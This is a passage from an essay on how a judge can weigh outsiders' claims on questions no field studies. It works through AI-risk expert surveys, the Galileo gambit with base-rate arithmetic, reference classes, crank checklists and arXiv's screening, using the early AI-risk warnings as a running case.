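Some leading AI researchers had considered the warnings by 2009. In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) commissioned a panel of 25 to consider the long-term effects of AI. The panel was asked to respond to fears that people would lose control of machines, with Good and Vinge cited in its remit. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panelists were generally skeptical of an intelligence explosion and of large-scale loss of control, but still wanted more research on how to verify the behavior of complex systems. The panelists who considered these fears also suggested telling the public why scientists were comfortable. However, the interim report gives little explanation, and AAAI's page on the panel lists no final report.

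A judge who read this in 2010 would have had good reason to suspect, as Karnofsky did, that the experts had privately rejected the claim. The obvious next step was to ask the panelists for their reasons, and someone did write to David McAllester, who had chaired that group. He replied that many people had supported the wording about comfort, but that he thought an "AI chain reaction" within a few decades should not be dismissed, and that he was trying his hardest to cause one.

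About five years later, Selman recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had found the warnings too alarmist and had seen no great urgency. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. This suggests that the panelists had been comfortable largely because progress was slow. Slow progress is a good reason to think that a danger is distant, but it doesn't show that the value alignment problem will be easy to solve when the time comes.

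*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, more people than Karnofsky could reach. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12 percent wanted less. People who knew a decisive objection would probably have answered differently. But *Superintelligence* had been out for two years by then, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what researchers thought in 2012.

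*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which respondents read a short statement of the alignment problem. Forty-one percent called it very important, and another 13 percent put it among the most important problems in the field. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Someone can accept that a problem is real and still leave it to other people, which an outsider could easily mistake for rejection.

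*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey answered by more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3 percent named existential risk as the one thing that worried them most, while the most common answer, malicious use, drew 11 percent. The question asked for a single worry, so a researcher who answered "jobs" may still take the danger of extinction seriously. Others plainly don't, including one who wrote that superintelligent AI going rogue was no worry at all compared with what people would do with much stupider AI.

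Karnofsky's guess about tools may also have been closer to the truth than he came to think. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 37 percent agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. Sixty-three percent had never heard of the usual counterargument, *instrumental convergence*, or knew only its name. It holds that systems with almost any goal will tend to seek certain other things, such as their own survival. The tool view was more common among experts less familiar with the argument (41 percent) than among those who knew it (29 percent).

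Field concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to learn the vocabulary. Only about 10 percent of those invited responded, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship. The 29 percent seem to have encountered the argument and kept their view. Many experts appear to have neglected the argument, while some appear to have considered and rejected it.

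### Boredom and hostility

Alexander also noticed that experts seem to oppose crackpots violently but respond to serious contrarians with something close to boredom. Biologists write many books against creationism, but he saw no large group of developmental psychologists denouncing Judith Rich Harris, who argued that parenting styles have little effect on how children turn out. Most psychiatrists had never heard of Irving Kirsch, a psychologist who thinks antidepressants work much less well than people believe. The few specialists who argued with him did so calmly and conceded many of his points.

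From 1997, Gene Ray maintained on his website Time Cube that each day is really four days happening at once, and serious astronomers ignored him. In 2002 he went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and offered $10,000 to any professor who could prove him wrong, but none of them tried. An unclaimed prize is therefore poor evidence that a theory is hard to refute.

Most cranks are much more obscure than Ray. Experts ignore nearly all of them, and they also ignore pioneers whose work they have never come across, so boredom is almost no evidence about an outsider whom no specialist has read. It may be better evidence once specialists know the work. If 80 percent of pioneers and 20 percent of cranks met with boredom at that stage, the likelihood ratio would be 4 in favor of a pioneer, but those figures are invented and nobody knows the real ones. Alexander compared contrarians he already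 respected with crackpots famous enough to have enemies. Hostility also depends on how much harm a claim could do. Doctors have a reason to answer someone who persuades parents to refuse vaccines, but astronomers lose nothing by ignoring Ray.

Splitting Ray's claim into parts works better than watching how astronomers react to him, because a claim can conflict with an established field even if nobody in the field has heard of the person making it. His claim that four days happen simultaneously contradicts what astronomers and physicists know about the Earth's rotation, and anyone can look that up.

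### How the check goes wrong

Fear of looking foolish distorts what specialists say. Some may keep quiet about an idea they privately take seriously, as Karnofsky suspected of some AI researchers. Others may repeat a standard dismissal to avoid admitting they have never thought about the question. It helps to ask in confidence, and to ask for an argument, since people repeating someone else's dismissal often can't answer a follow-up question. But even an anonymous survey misses experts who decline to take it. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who had sat on the 2009 panel, refused to take the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the perspective of an "AI-doomer", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. His objection would not appear in a count of completed surveys.

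Outsiders can also try to escape refutation by claiming that no field studies their question. The easiest way is to describe the question so broadly that no profession covers all of it. A homeopath could say that no field studies the whole person, which may be true, but chemists and clinical researchers can still test what a remedy contains and whether it works. Another way is to disqualify experts one by one as they object. Ray took this to the extreme by accusing all of modern science of conspiring against him.

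To guard against this, the judge should choose the relevant fields without the outsider's help and before hearing what the specialists think. The same applies to the people who warned about AI. Karnofsky had a point that building AI systems does not make someone an expert on when AI will transform society. But if a warning depends on a mistake about how machine learning works, a machine-learning researcher can refute it without having thought about catastrophe.

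## Setting the starting odds and answering the Galileo gambit

Once a judge knows whether experts rejected a claim or never examined it, the judge can estimate how likely the outsider was to be right before looking at their conduct or work. These starting odds come from the *base rate*, the share of outsiders of a given kind who turn out to be right. Later evidence then raises or lowers the odds. Some outsiders argue that their starting odds should be very favorable because people are laughing at them, as people once laughed at Galileo.

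### Where the gambit fails

The *Galileo gambit* is the inference that a claim is probably right because the establishment mocks or rejects it. It confuses how likely people are to mock an outsider who is right with how likely a mocked outsider is to be right. The two can be very different, just as nearly all professional basketball players are tall but very few tall people play professional basketball.

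Suppose 10 of 1,000 outsiders are right, and that critics mock 80 percent of those who are right and 90 percent of those who are wrong. These figures are invented for illustration.

| | Critics mock them | Critics don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong | 891 | 99 | 990 |
| Total | 899 | 101 | 1,000 |

Of the 899 outsiders whom critics mocked, only 8 were right. That is about 0.9 percent, slightly below the 1 percent chance an outsider had before anyone knew about the mockery. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 90, or about 0.89, so the judge learns almost nothing from the mockery. Someone using the gambit concludes that mockery is a good sign because critics mocked 8 of the 10 outsiders who were right, but this ignores the 891 mocked outsiders who were wrong.

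Mockery would be good evidence that an outsider is right only if critics rarely mocked people who were wrong. Even if critics mocked all 10 of the outsiders who were right, a mocked outsider would have an even chance of being right only if they mocked just 10 of the 990 who were wrong.

### The name and the usual replies

The name was already in use in March 2005, when the surgeon David Gorski wrote about the tactic in *The Galileo Gambit* on Respectful Insolence. A 2017 version with the same title, published under his pen name, Orac, adds that others call the tactic the Semmelweis gambit, after Ignaz Semmelweis, the obstetrician whose colleagues resisted his advice to wash their hands.

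The best-known reply to the Galileo gambit predates the term "Galileo gambit." The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the clown" (Today in Science History, *Bozo Quotes*). The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the same point about persecution, saying that to attain Galileo's status, a man "must also be right" (Today in Science History, *Stephen Jay Gould*). The astrophysicist Mario Livio said in an interview that most people who speak against the mainstream are wrong (*How Galileo Battled the Science Deniers of His Time*, 2020).

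Michael Shermer, a writer on pseudoscience quoted in Respectful Insolence, wrote that for every Galileo there are "a thousand (or ten thousand)" unknowns whose claims never convince other scientists. Shermer had not counted them, so the numbers are a figure of speech.

In *The Seven Warning Signs of Bogus Science*, the physicist Robert Park (2003) lists a discoverer's claim that a powerful establishment is suppressing their work as a sign that the science is bad. This goes further than Sagan's reply, which implies only that mockery doesn't count in an outsider's favor. Both can be right, because many people are mocked without ever presenting the mockery as evidence.

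### What people who cite Galileo usually mean

The linguist Marianne Doury studied about thirty French television debates on astrology, parapsychology and similar subjects, broadcast between 1988 and 1993. Defenders of these subjects often compared themselves to Galileo and their critics to the Inquisition. Finocchiaro (2015), in *The Argument Form "Appeal to Galileo"*, reports her findings and argues that hardly anyone reasons as crudely as the usual replies suggest. In his view, even astrologers are making an analogy, not arguing that a claim is true because everyone rejects it. He says they usually point to similarities besides rejection, such as critics with religious or financial motives.

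The analogy can support a strong conclusion, that people should accept the claim, or a moderate one, that they should suspend judgment until somebody has looked into it. The moderate version is sometimes reasonable. In 1988 the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste reported that a substance known to trigger an allergic reaction in blood cells still did so after 60 or even 120 tenfold dilutions. After about 24, the water probably contained none of it. When the journal *Nature* rejected his paper, Benveniste telephoned its editor, John Maddox, to protest that it was suppressing a great discovery. Maddox later recalled that Benveniste compared himself to Galileo, either in that call or later.

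*Nature* published the paper on condition that a team of investigators visit the laboratory. In July the team kept Benveniste's researchers from knowing which samples were which, and the effect disappeared. Benveniste got the hearing called for in the moderate version, but he never accepted the result and increasingly saw himself as a new Galileo. Unowned questions often have no such test, so an outsider can keep asking people to suspend judgment indefinitely.

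Finocchiaro recommends testing whether the analogy holds. Galileo gave detailed reasons for thinking that the Earth moves, so someone who merely denies what scientists say is not in his position. Gorski calls Galileo a bad example for pseudoscientists because the Church, not his fellow scientists, persecuted him. But Finocchiaro points out that some scientific peers also opposed Galileo because of their own work in astronomy, and he thinks this kind of opposition is legitimate and even necessary. Both sides of a dispute can also compare themselves to Galileo. In a 2011 debate about climate change, Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, said that "Galileo got outvoted for a spell," and defenders of climate science replied that it was they who followed Galileo's methods.

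Critics can also answer with a different precedent, such as cold fusion, the 1989 claim that a tabletop apparatus could produce nuclear energy. The argument is then about whether the new claim is more like Galileo's or more like cold fusion. Finocchiaro thinks it is usually easier to compare the new claim to an ordinary failure, because Galileo was so exceptional.

### Why lists of vindicated outsiders mislead

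People who use the gambit often list scientists whose colleagues ridiculed them before accepting their ideas. Even an accurate list can't give a base rate, because it leaves out the outsiders who were wrong. Fifty successes might come from a hundred outsiders or from a million. Drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted is called *survivorship bias*.

The lists are often inaccurate too. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a list that was spreading online. He gave an entry a full point if the story of rejection was basically right and half a point if it was partly right.

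| Scientist and idea | What Alexander found | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Svante Arrhenius, charged atoms in solutions | His examiners were unconvinced, but leading chemists competed to work with him | 0 |
| Hannes Alfvén, plasma physics in space | Astronomers ignored his ideas for thirty years | 1 |
| John Baird, television | No sign that scientists called him a swindler; witnesses were amazed | 0 |
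| Robert Bakker, warm-blooded dinosaurs | He learned the theory from his professor at Yale | 0 |
| John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, the transistor | Nobody ridiculed them, and the list's compiler had retracted part of the story | 0 |
| J Harlen Bretz, a vast ancient flood in Washington State | Geologists scorned the idea for decades | 1 |
| Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, black holes | One eminent astronomer attacked him, while other leading physicists quietly supported him | ½ |
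| Ernst Chladni, meteorites | Scientists scorned his work for only a few years | ½ |
| Francis Crick and James Watson, DNA | Nobody ridiculed them; academic politics lay behind an order to stop | 0 |
| Christian Doppler, the Doppler effect | No sign of the supposed decades of opposition; he died highly respected | 0 |

The total is 3 points out of 10, which Alexander calls "only a third." Most of the others met doubt only briefly, kept their colleagues' respect because of their other work, or had a sizable minority who agreed with them. He guesses that recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty.

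Alexander relied partly on Wikipedia and short online biographies, so a historian might score some entries differently. Still, his tally weakens the gambit's premise that scientists usually mock people who turn out to be right. If critics mocked only 3 of the 10 outsiders who were right in the earlier example, and 891 of the others, a mocked outsider would have about one chance in 300 of being right. The real share of correct outsiders who were mocked may be even lower, because the compiler was looking for people whom scientists had mocked.

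### Gradowski's case for the fringe

Laura Gradowski, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks that scientists dismiss unorthodox ideas too readily. Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, calls a theory "fringe" if it is largely missing from its discipline's journals, emphasizes anomalies or reinterprets familiar data, and breaks several scientific norms. This definition leaves open whether the theory is true. She then argues from history that many theories now in the mainstream began on the fringe, and that scientists' intolerance delayed research on them:

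- **Continental drift.** The meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in the early 1910s that continents move. Geologists ridiculed the idea, and few papers on it appeared between 1930 and 1960. It became mainstream around 1967. By geologists' own accounts, neglecting it delayed progress in predicting earthquakes and finding natural resources.
- **Magnetic sense in birds.** A naturalist suggested in 1859 that birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field. In 1879 the biologist August Weismann called the idea absurd. In 1966 Wolfgang Wiltschko and Friedrich Merkel used electric coils to shift magnetic north around caged robins, and the birds changed direction to match.
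- **Endosymbiosis.** Fifteen journals rejected Lynn Margulis's paper arguing that some parts of complex cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Others had proposed versions of the idea decades earlier.
- **Milky seas.** Sailors had long reported glowing water stretching to the horizon, including 235 sightings between 1915 and 1993. Scientists routinely put the reports down to hallucination, until researchers confirmed one in 2005 with old satellite images.
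- **Handwashing.** Doctors resisted the idea that they were carrying childbed fever on their hands. Gradowski blames this intolerance for decades of deadly infections.

Not all of these cases show that intolerance caused the delay. By Gradowski's own account, researchers tested birds' magnetic sense several times before 1966, once by attaching a magnet to a carrier pigeon, and found no effect. Nobody knew of a mechanism, and the Earth's field seemed too weak for an animal to detect. Poor experiments may have caused much of that delay. Semmelweis may himself have slowed the acceptance of handwashing, since Gorski notes that he refused to publish his results for years. The case of the milky seas is stronger, because the satellite images already existed and someone only had to look at them.

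Gradowski also answers the objection that tolerating fringe theories would cost too much. Tolerance, as she defines it, requires at a minimum that scientists not interfere with people who work on a fringe theory. They don't have to believe the theory or work on it themselves. She argues that most fringe researchers fund their own work, while established teams waste money by repeating each other's studies, and that debunking takes effort too. She answers the worry that tolerance would confuse the public by arguing that visible attempts to silence fringe ideas make distrust worse.

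Gradowski's answer works best for research that its supporters pay for and that puts nobody else at risk. It works less well when officials act on a fringe theory. She acknowledges that the South African government under Thabo Mbeki took seriously the theory that no virus causes AIDS, and that, by mainstream accounts, earlier drug treatment might have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. She thinks nobody can yet reliably calculate the harms and benefits of tolerance in general.

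Gradowski's cases cannot establish a base rate, because she chose theories that had succeeded. She says that most fringe theories seem to fail, but that this is unsurprising when scientists discourage work on them. That is a fair point about survivorship bias, since some correct ideas may have disappeared because nobody was willing to test them, but we don't know how many. She also observes that nearly all the successful fringe theories she has studied came from people outside the relevant field or outside institutions. An outsider could easily turn this into another version of the gambit by mistaking the share of successes that came from outsiders for the share of outsiders who succeed.

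Her cases do show that dismissing an idea can do harm, which matters even when the odds are poor. If an idea has a 1 percent chance of being right, checking it costs $10,000, and missing it would cost $10 million if it were right, the expected loss from not checking is $100,000. The check is worth paying for if it would reliably detect a correct idea, even though it will probably find nothing. A judge can accept this without raising the starting odds.

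### Choosing a reference class

A *reference class* is the group whose record a judge uses to set the starting odds. Nearly all the people in these examples, whether they succeeded or failed, contradicted an established field or asked its experts to accept something they had reason to doubt. Experts who reject a claim have usually compared it with a large body of evidence, so people who contradict an established field deserve very low starting odds. Shermer's thousand to one is a reasonable guess for them, though it isn't a measurement.

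Someone working on an unowned question hasn't failed that comparison, so the same odds would be too harsh. A better reference class is people who raised a question nobody was studying. GiveWell's founders belong to it, but so does everyone who raised a neglected question that turned out to be pointless, and those people are much harder to find. The lack of a field also hurts the outsider, because nobody has corrected the mistakes in their answer.

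The starting odds should therefore depend on what the judge wants to know. As a rough guess, the odds might be 1 to 10 that a serious-looking outsider has raised an unowned question worth studying. If one in ten of those who raise a good question also confidently gives the right answer, the chance of both is 1/11 × 1/10, or about 1 in 110. A judge with better information about similar people should replace these numbers.

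The choice of class can matter more than any single marker. If later evidence favors the outsider by 20 to 1, starting odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1 to 50, while starting odds of 1 to 10 become 2 to 1. An outsider can raise the starting odds by choosing a flattering class, such as "people who noticed a danger early," and a critic can lower them by choosing "people who think the world is ending." It is safer to choose the class before looking closely at the individual, using features anyone can check. If two classes seem reasonable, the judge should try both and see whether the decision changes.

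An outsider belongs in the reference class of people who contradict a field if specialists have examined and rejected the claim, and in the class of people who raise new questions if specialists have never considered it. Different parts of a claim may need different classes.

In 2005, a skeptic might have grouped the AI warnings with other predictions of the end of humanity. Every such prediction whose date has passed has failed, but nobody would be left to record a success, so this record is less informative than it looks. It does show that people can become confident of doom on poor grounds. The suggestion that the value alignment problem deserved study belonged with new questions, since few AI researchers had considered it. The dates given in the warnings belonged with forecasts of new technology, and by 2005 Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century had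 already failed. A judge could therefore have given the question fairly generous starting odds and the timetable much worse ones.

### Whether the people who warned about AI used the gambit

Alexander recalls that he and many of his friends thought they were right about AI risk and the scientific consensus was wrong. Self-appointed defenders of that consensus called them crackpots. When he checked, he found no such consensus. He had made the same mistake about unreliable research findings, a problem he once thought he alone had noticed. A poll in *Nature* later found that 90 percent of scientists considered it a crisis.

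Someone who believes they are defying a consensus is using the Galileo gambit only if they also treat the consensus's hostility as evidence that they are right. Alexander doesn't describe anyone doing that, and his memories of his own circle don't show how Yudkowsky or Bostrom argued in the early 2000s. Yudkowsky's later argument about missing funding, in *Hero Licensing*, only removes a reason for doubt. Someone using the gambit would say that the lack of funding shows the problem is important.

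Alexander also takes the AI case as evidence that science accepts strange ideas quickly, because only about ten years passed between Bostrom's early papers and partial acceptance by the field. But Wiener published his warning in *Science* in 1960, and the delay from then was more than fifty years. Gradowski's delays also depend on the starting date, since a mapmaker suggested as early as 1596 that continents move.

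The early warnings about AI could now appear on a list of vindicated outsiders, at least for raising a question that many researchers study. They would be as misleading as any other entry. People remember them because the subject became important, and have mostly forgotten equally strange warnings from 2000 about things that came to nothing.

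## Which signs of crankery still work without a field

Starting odds describe a whole class of outsiders, so judging an individual requires evidence about that person. Skeptics and scientists have published checklists of crank signs since the early 1950s. Most of them had in mind a crank who thinks Einstein was wrong, and they could compare that person's work with physics. A question that no field studies has no similar body of knowledge to compare the work with, so many of the signs become useless.

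### The main checklists

Martin Gardner, later a columnist on mathematical games, expanded his 1950 article on the "hermit scientist" into a book in 1952. Scientific American quotes his signs of a crank, the most important being that cranks work in almost total isolation from their colleagues. The next is a tendency toward paranoia. The crank considers himself a genius and his colleagues blockheads, believes that they persecute him, attacks the greatest scientists and the best-established theories, and often writes in jargon he coined. Gardner did not count every unproven idea as crankery. He called the expanding universe a debatable hypothesis that still lacked data, and astronomers now accept it.

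Baez, in *The Crackpot Index* (1998), turned such signs into a half-joking points system for physics. According to a note in *A Simple Method for Rating Potentially Revolutionary Contributions to Physics*, a reprint of the index, Baez learned to spot crackpots while moderating an online physics forum. Every theory starts with −5 points and gains 1 for each statement widely agreed to be false, 5 for each word in capital letters, 10 for offering prize money to anyone who finds a flaw, 40 for alleging a conspiracy by the scientific establishment, and 50 for claiming a revolution without testable predictions. Gene Ray's $10,000 challenge would have added 10 points to his score. Someone who opens by mentioning twenty years of work (10), stresses that it was solitary (10 more), compares himself to Einstein (10), alleges a conspiracy (40) and claims a revolution without testable predictions (50)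 scores 115 after the starting −5.

The points reflect Baez's opinion, not a count of how often cranks and physicists do these things. *Crackpot Index* (1998), a message to Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, reproduces an earlier version. That version gave 30 points for a comparison to Galileo, which now gets 40, and 40 points for the missing predictions.

In *The Alternative-Science Respectability Checklist* (2007), the physicist Sean Carroll told would-be revolutionaries to learn the field, confront its fundamental objections to their claim, and present the discovery completely and clearly. Suppose a theory does away with dark matter but conflicts with a standard method of calculation. A cosmologist will look in the introduction for an explanation of why the method doesn't apply, and will throw the paper away if there isn't one. Carroll also wanted strangers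 to be able to use a theory, because he had met too many people who asked for an experimental result and promised to explain it afterward.

Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, looked at how fringe physicists organize themselves. Bartlett interviewed 17 of them and attended three of their conferences. They argue that ordinary science involves a constant tension between individual originality and the authority of the group. *Pathological individualism* means prizing individual brilliance without recognizing that it has to be in tension with the group's authority.

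The clearest example was the Natural Philosophy Alliance, an association of dissident physicists, which accepted no authority "except logic and empirical data." Collins and colleagues point out that anyone who took this literally could never trust another person's observations or calculations. At the Alliance's conference, one delegate argued for an expanding Earth and another for an electric universe, and they shared little except opposition to the mainstream. The sociologists contrast the dissidents with Grigori Perelman, who was just as individualistic and didn't submit the missing steps in a proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal, but posted them where other mathematicians would check them.

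### Three kinds of sign

The lists mix signs that depend on very different kinds of evidence. For example, *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, Caldwell's version for number theory, subtracts 5 points for each refereed publication in a closely related area of mathematics. A judge can apply that item only if there are journals and referees.

| Kind of sign | Examples | What the judge compares |
|---|---|---|
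| Needs a field | Isolation from colleagues (Gardner), statements widely agreed to be false (Baez), basic competence (Carroll), refereed papers (Caldwell) | The outsider's work with accepted results, or the outsider's career with a normal one |
| Conduct | Persecution stories (Gardner, Baez), clinging to a claim after careful correction (Baez), hiding how an experiment works (Carroll) | How the outsider behaves with how a serious person would |
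| Surface style | Words in capitals and misspelled names (Baez), coined jargon (Gardner) | The look and wording of the text with professional writing |

A few items belong to both the style group and the conduct group. For example, Baez penalizes coining a new term, which is a matter of style, only if the author doesn't properly define it, which is a matter of conduct.

### Why signs that need a field fail

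When no field studies a question, pioneers have no colleagues working on it. They usually have no refereed papers on it either, and neither do cranks. Suppose that, among people with new theories of gravity, 30 percent of pioneers and 90 percent of cranks have never published a refereed paper in physics. Having no papers is then three times as likely for a crank as for a pioneer, which is fairly strong evidence of crankery. But if 95 percent of both groups lack refereed papers on a question no field studies, the lack of papers doesn't help distinguish them.

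Experts may depend on such comparisons more than they realize. Collins and colleagues asked gravitational-wave physicists why they had ignored a published paper that questioned the basis of their work. The physicists said that they had never heard of the journal or the author, that the author had little record of achievement, and that attacks on relativity were long out of date. These are sensible shortcuts for a busy physicist, but almost all of them would also rule out a pioneer working on a question that no field owns.

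The preprint server arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, has made this kind of screening routine. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy*, trace how it developed:

- **Reclassification.** In October 1996 arXiv created a "general physics" category for papers by people with conventional backgrounds whose work no longer interested other physicists. To a layperson it looks like any other category, but many physicists treat it as a quarantine. In the mid-2010s it took in about 30 papers a month, while the specialist physics categories took in about 3,500.
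- **Refereeability.** From the mid to late 1990s, moderators rejected papers that a competent journal editor wouldn't even send to referees.
- **Endorsement.** Since January 2004, first-time authors have needed established authors to vouch for them, although for many years a university affiliation could be enough.

Software does much of the sorting at arXiv. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) explains that arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, wanted a program that would assign papers to subjects by their technical vocabulary. He was surprised to find that the occasional paper it could not place was usually fringe science. A second program measures how often an author uses very common words, a habit people pick up unconsciously from reading and writing in a field. Ginsparg said he had accidentally built "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering."

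This works reasonably well for physics. Moderators reject only about 1 percent of physics submissions outright, and arXiv asks them to accept a paper when in doubt. One moderator told Reyes-Galindo that if a paper doesn't fit anywhere, perhaps "there is really nothing there to put." But a paper on a question that belongs to no field may fit nowhere because nobody has created a category for it. Ginsparg noticed that the filter flags authors who combine subjects from different fields, as someone warning about AI in 2003 would have had to do.

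The screening sometimes catches competent physicists too. A paper by a researcher at a well-regarded institution ended up in general physics. It used unusual mathematical techniques, and a scientist who knew them did not think the author was a crank, but said that one of the diagrams would make physicists think "crackpot!" Physicists once considered the foundations of quantum theory barely respectable, but the subject later became fashionable. The historian David Kaiser argues that some of the work done on its fringes proved valuable for quantum computing and cryptography.

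Comparison with an established field can still be useful for the parts of a claim that the field covers. In 2003 there was hardly any literature on AI catastrophe for an author to know, but a reader could reasonably expect someone writing about it to know some computer science.

### What conduct can show

A judge doesn't need a field to notice that someone explains every rejection as persecution. Gardner's crank never considers that journals might have rejected his papers because of errors in them. The accusation is even stranger on a neglected question, because hardly anyone has looked at the work, let alone tried to suppress it. Claiming that others know he is right and are hiding it also requires evidence about their motives, which an outsider rarely has. A complaint that nobody has studied the question is different, because it may well be true and anyone can check it.

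At some fringe gatherings, Collins and colleagues heard people casually blame a Jewish conspiracy for the survival of relativity. The senior physicists they wrote to had never come across such talk in their profession. Such a conspiracy theory is therefore strong evidence of crankery, but many fringe physicists would be horrified by it, so a judge can conclude little from its absence.

Carroll's demand for clarity may be the most useful test for a question that no field owns. A judge can ask whether strangers can restate the argument, find its assumptions and work out its implications without consulting the inventor. Writing that clearly takes effort, and someone who wants to avoid refutation has a reason to stay vague. A clear argument can still be wrong, but others can more easily show where.

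Good manners and practical competence are less informative. In Scientific American's *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy*, the science writer John Horgan describes Jim Carter, a trailer-park owner who explained all of physics with springs made of smaller springs. Carter tested his theory by blowing smoke rings with a device made from trash cans, rubber sheets and a disco smoke machine. He was charming and didn't fit Gardner's picture of the crank as a paranoid hermit. He had also invented an inflatable bag that the US Navy uses to raise sunken objects.

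Pauling and Fred Hoyle were both distinguished scientists who behaved like cranks outside the work that made them famous. Hoyle helped explain how stars make heavier elements, but he once tried to convince Horgan that AIDS came from an American military experiment and that flu viruses came from outer space. A judge should therefore give more weight to how someone behaves on the question at hand than to their reputation elsewhere.

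Baez's highest-scoring item, the absence of testable predictions, also applies to some respected work. Horgan and the science writer Margaret Wertheim think parts of string theory and cosmology are even harder to test than Carter's springs. When no field studies a question about the distant future, pioneers and cranks alike may have few early tests to offer, but a judge can still ask whether the outsider has tried to provide some.

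### Scoring the Singularity Institute

The people around the early AI warnings knew about these lists. Yudkowsky was a regular on the Extropians list in the late 1990s, and whoever posted the index there in February 1998 suggested that members should take several of its items to heart. Here is how the Singularity Institute did in the 2000s:

| Sign | The institute's record | Weight |
|---|---|---|
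| Isolation (Gardner) | Bad: a self-taught founder, few AI researchers and mostly self-published papers | Almost none for the question, but considerable for the plan to build an AI |
| Coined terms (Gardner, Baez) | Bad: "Friendly AI," "seed AI," "coherent extrapolated volition" | Little, except where the meaning stayed vague |
| Grand self-assessment (Gardner) | Bad: a tiny group hoped to build the machine that would decide humanity's future | Considerable for its answers, little for the question |
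| Contempt for colleagues (Gardner) | Mixed: Yudkowsky put much of the neglect down to other people's errors of reasoning | Some |
| Persecution stories (Gardner, Baez) | Fairly good: its explanation for the neglect did not require a plot | Modest |
| Opposition as the main purpose (Collins and colleagues) | Good: it wanted to add a question to AI research, not overthrow computer science | Modest |
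| Pathological individualism (Collins and colleagues) | Mixed: one man's ideas dominated, but supporters shared and discussed them, and it held public conferences | Some |
| Clear presentation (Carroll) | Mixed: it published long explanations, but even sympathetic readers found its position ambiguous | Considerable |
| Capitals and misspellings (Baez) | Good | Little |

The institute's isolation matters for only some of its claims. No research community was studying the value alignment problem, so the institute had no colleagues to consult about it. But many people knew how hard it was to build AI systems, and a small group that planned to build a very advanced one without much contact with them deserved the low marks Gardner would have given it. The institute wasn't completely isolated, since Yudkowsky contributed two chapters to a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited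 for Oxford University Press.

A new question needs some new words. "Value alignment problem" was once an unfamiliar term, and researchers now use it routinely. The version of Baez's index that circulated in early 1998 had no penalty for coined terms, and the later version penalizes only those that the author doesn't properly define. The institute explained "Friendly AI" at book length in 2001. In 2004, Yudkowsky used the name "coherent extrapolated volition" for roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The idea remained far too vague for anyone to program, which is a better reason to criticize it than its odd name.

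Grand self-assessment is the most damaging of the institute's bad marks. Anyone who thinks a danger could end humanity has to say that the subject is enormously important, so that part of the grandeur follows from the claim. But the claim doesn't imply that one's own small group is especially fit to deal with the danger. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky complained that the institute seemed to think its people unusually rational without much evidence. A reader who agreed had good reason to distrust the institute's confident answers.

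The argument was presented unclearly at first, but readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could later follow much the same case without knowing anything about the institute. This suggests that the argument did not depend on its inventor's personal authority, as a crank's theory often does. Someone evaluating the argument in 2005 could not have known this, but could have tried to summarize it on one page and asked a skeptical friend to find the weakest step.

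### Why style has lost its value

Even before AI systems could write papers, style was a poor guide for laypeople. Most of the papers that arXiv rejected or quarantined looked like ordinary scientific papers, according to Collins and colleagues. Specialists and Ginsparg's software could still detect outsiders because they lacked small habits of wording that are very hard to imitate without years in a field.

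Machine-written papers used to be even easier to detect. *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010) describes a test of a simple classifier on 100 real papers and 100 nonsense computer-science papers generated by the program SCIgen. The classifier relied on features such as word repetition and got only 2 of the 200 wrong.

AI systems can now give anyone's theory fluent prose, standard section headings, equations and professional formatting. Suppose that 80 percent of pioneers and 20 percent of cranks used to produce professional-looking papers, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the shares are now 95 and 90 percent, the ratio is about 1.06, and a polished paper barely changes the odds that its author is a pioneer. These figures are invented, but the true ratio has probably fallen too. Ragged writing is also harder to interpret now, since it may only mean that the author wrote the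 paper without help.

Submissions to arXiv show how much easier it has become to produce papers, now that AI has removed the practical limit on how fast anyone can write them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the server received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and that the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, arXiv limited every author to two new submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris called this a stopgap. Submissions still rose, to about 42,000 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

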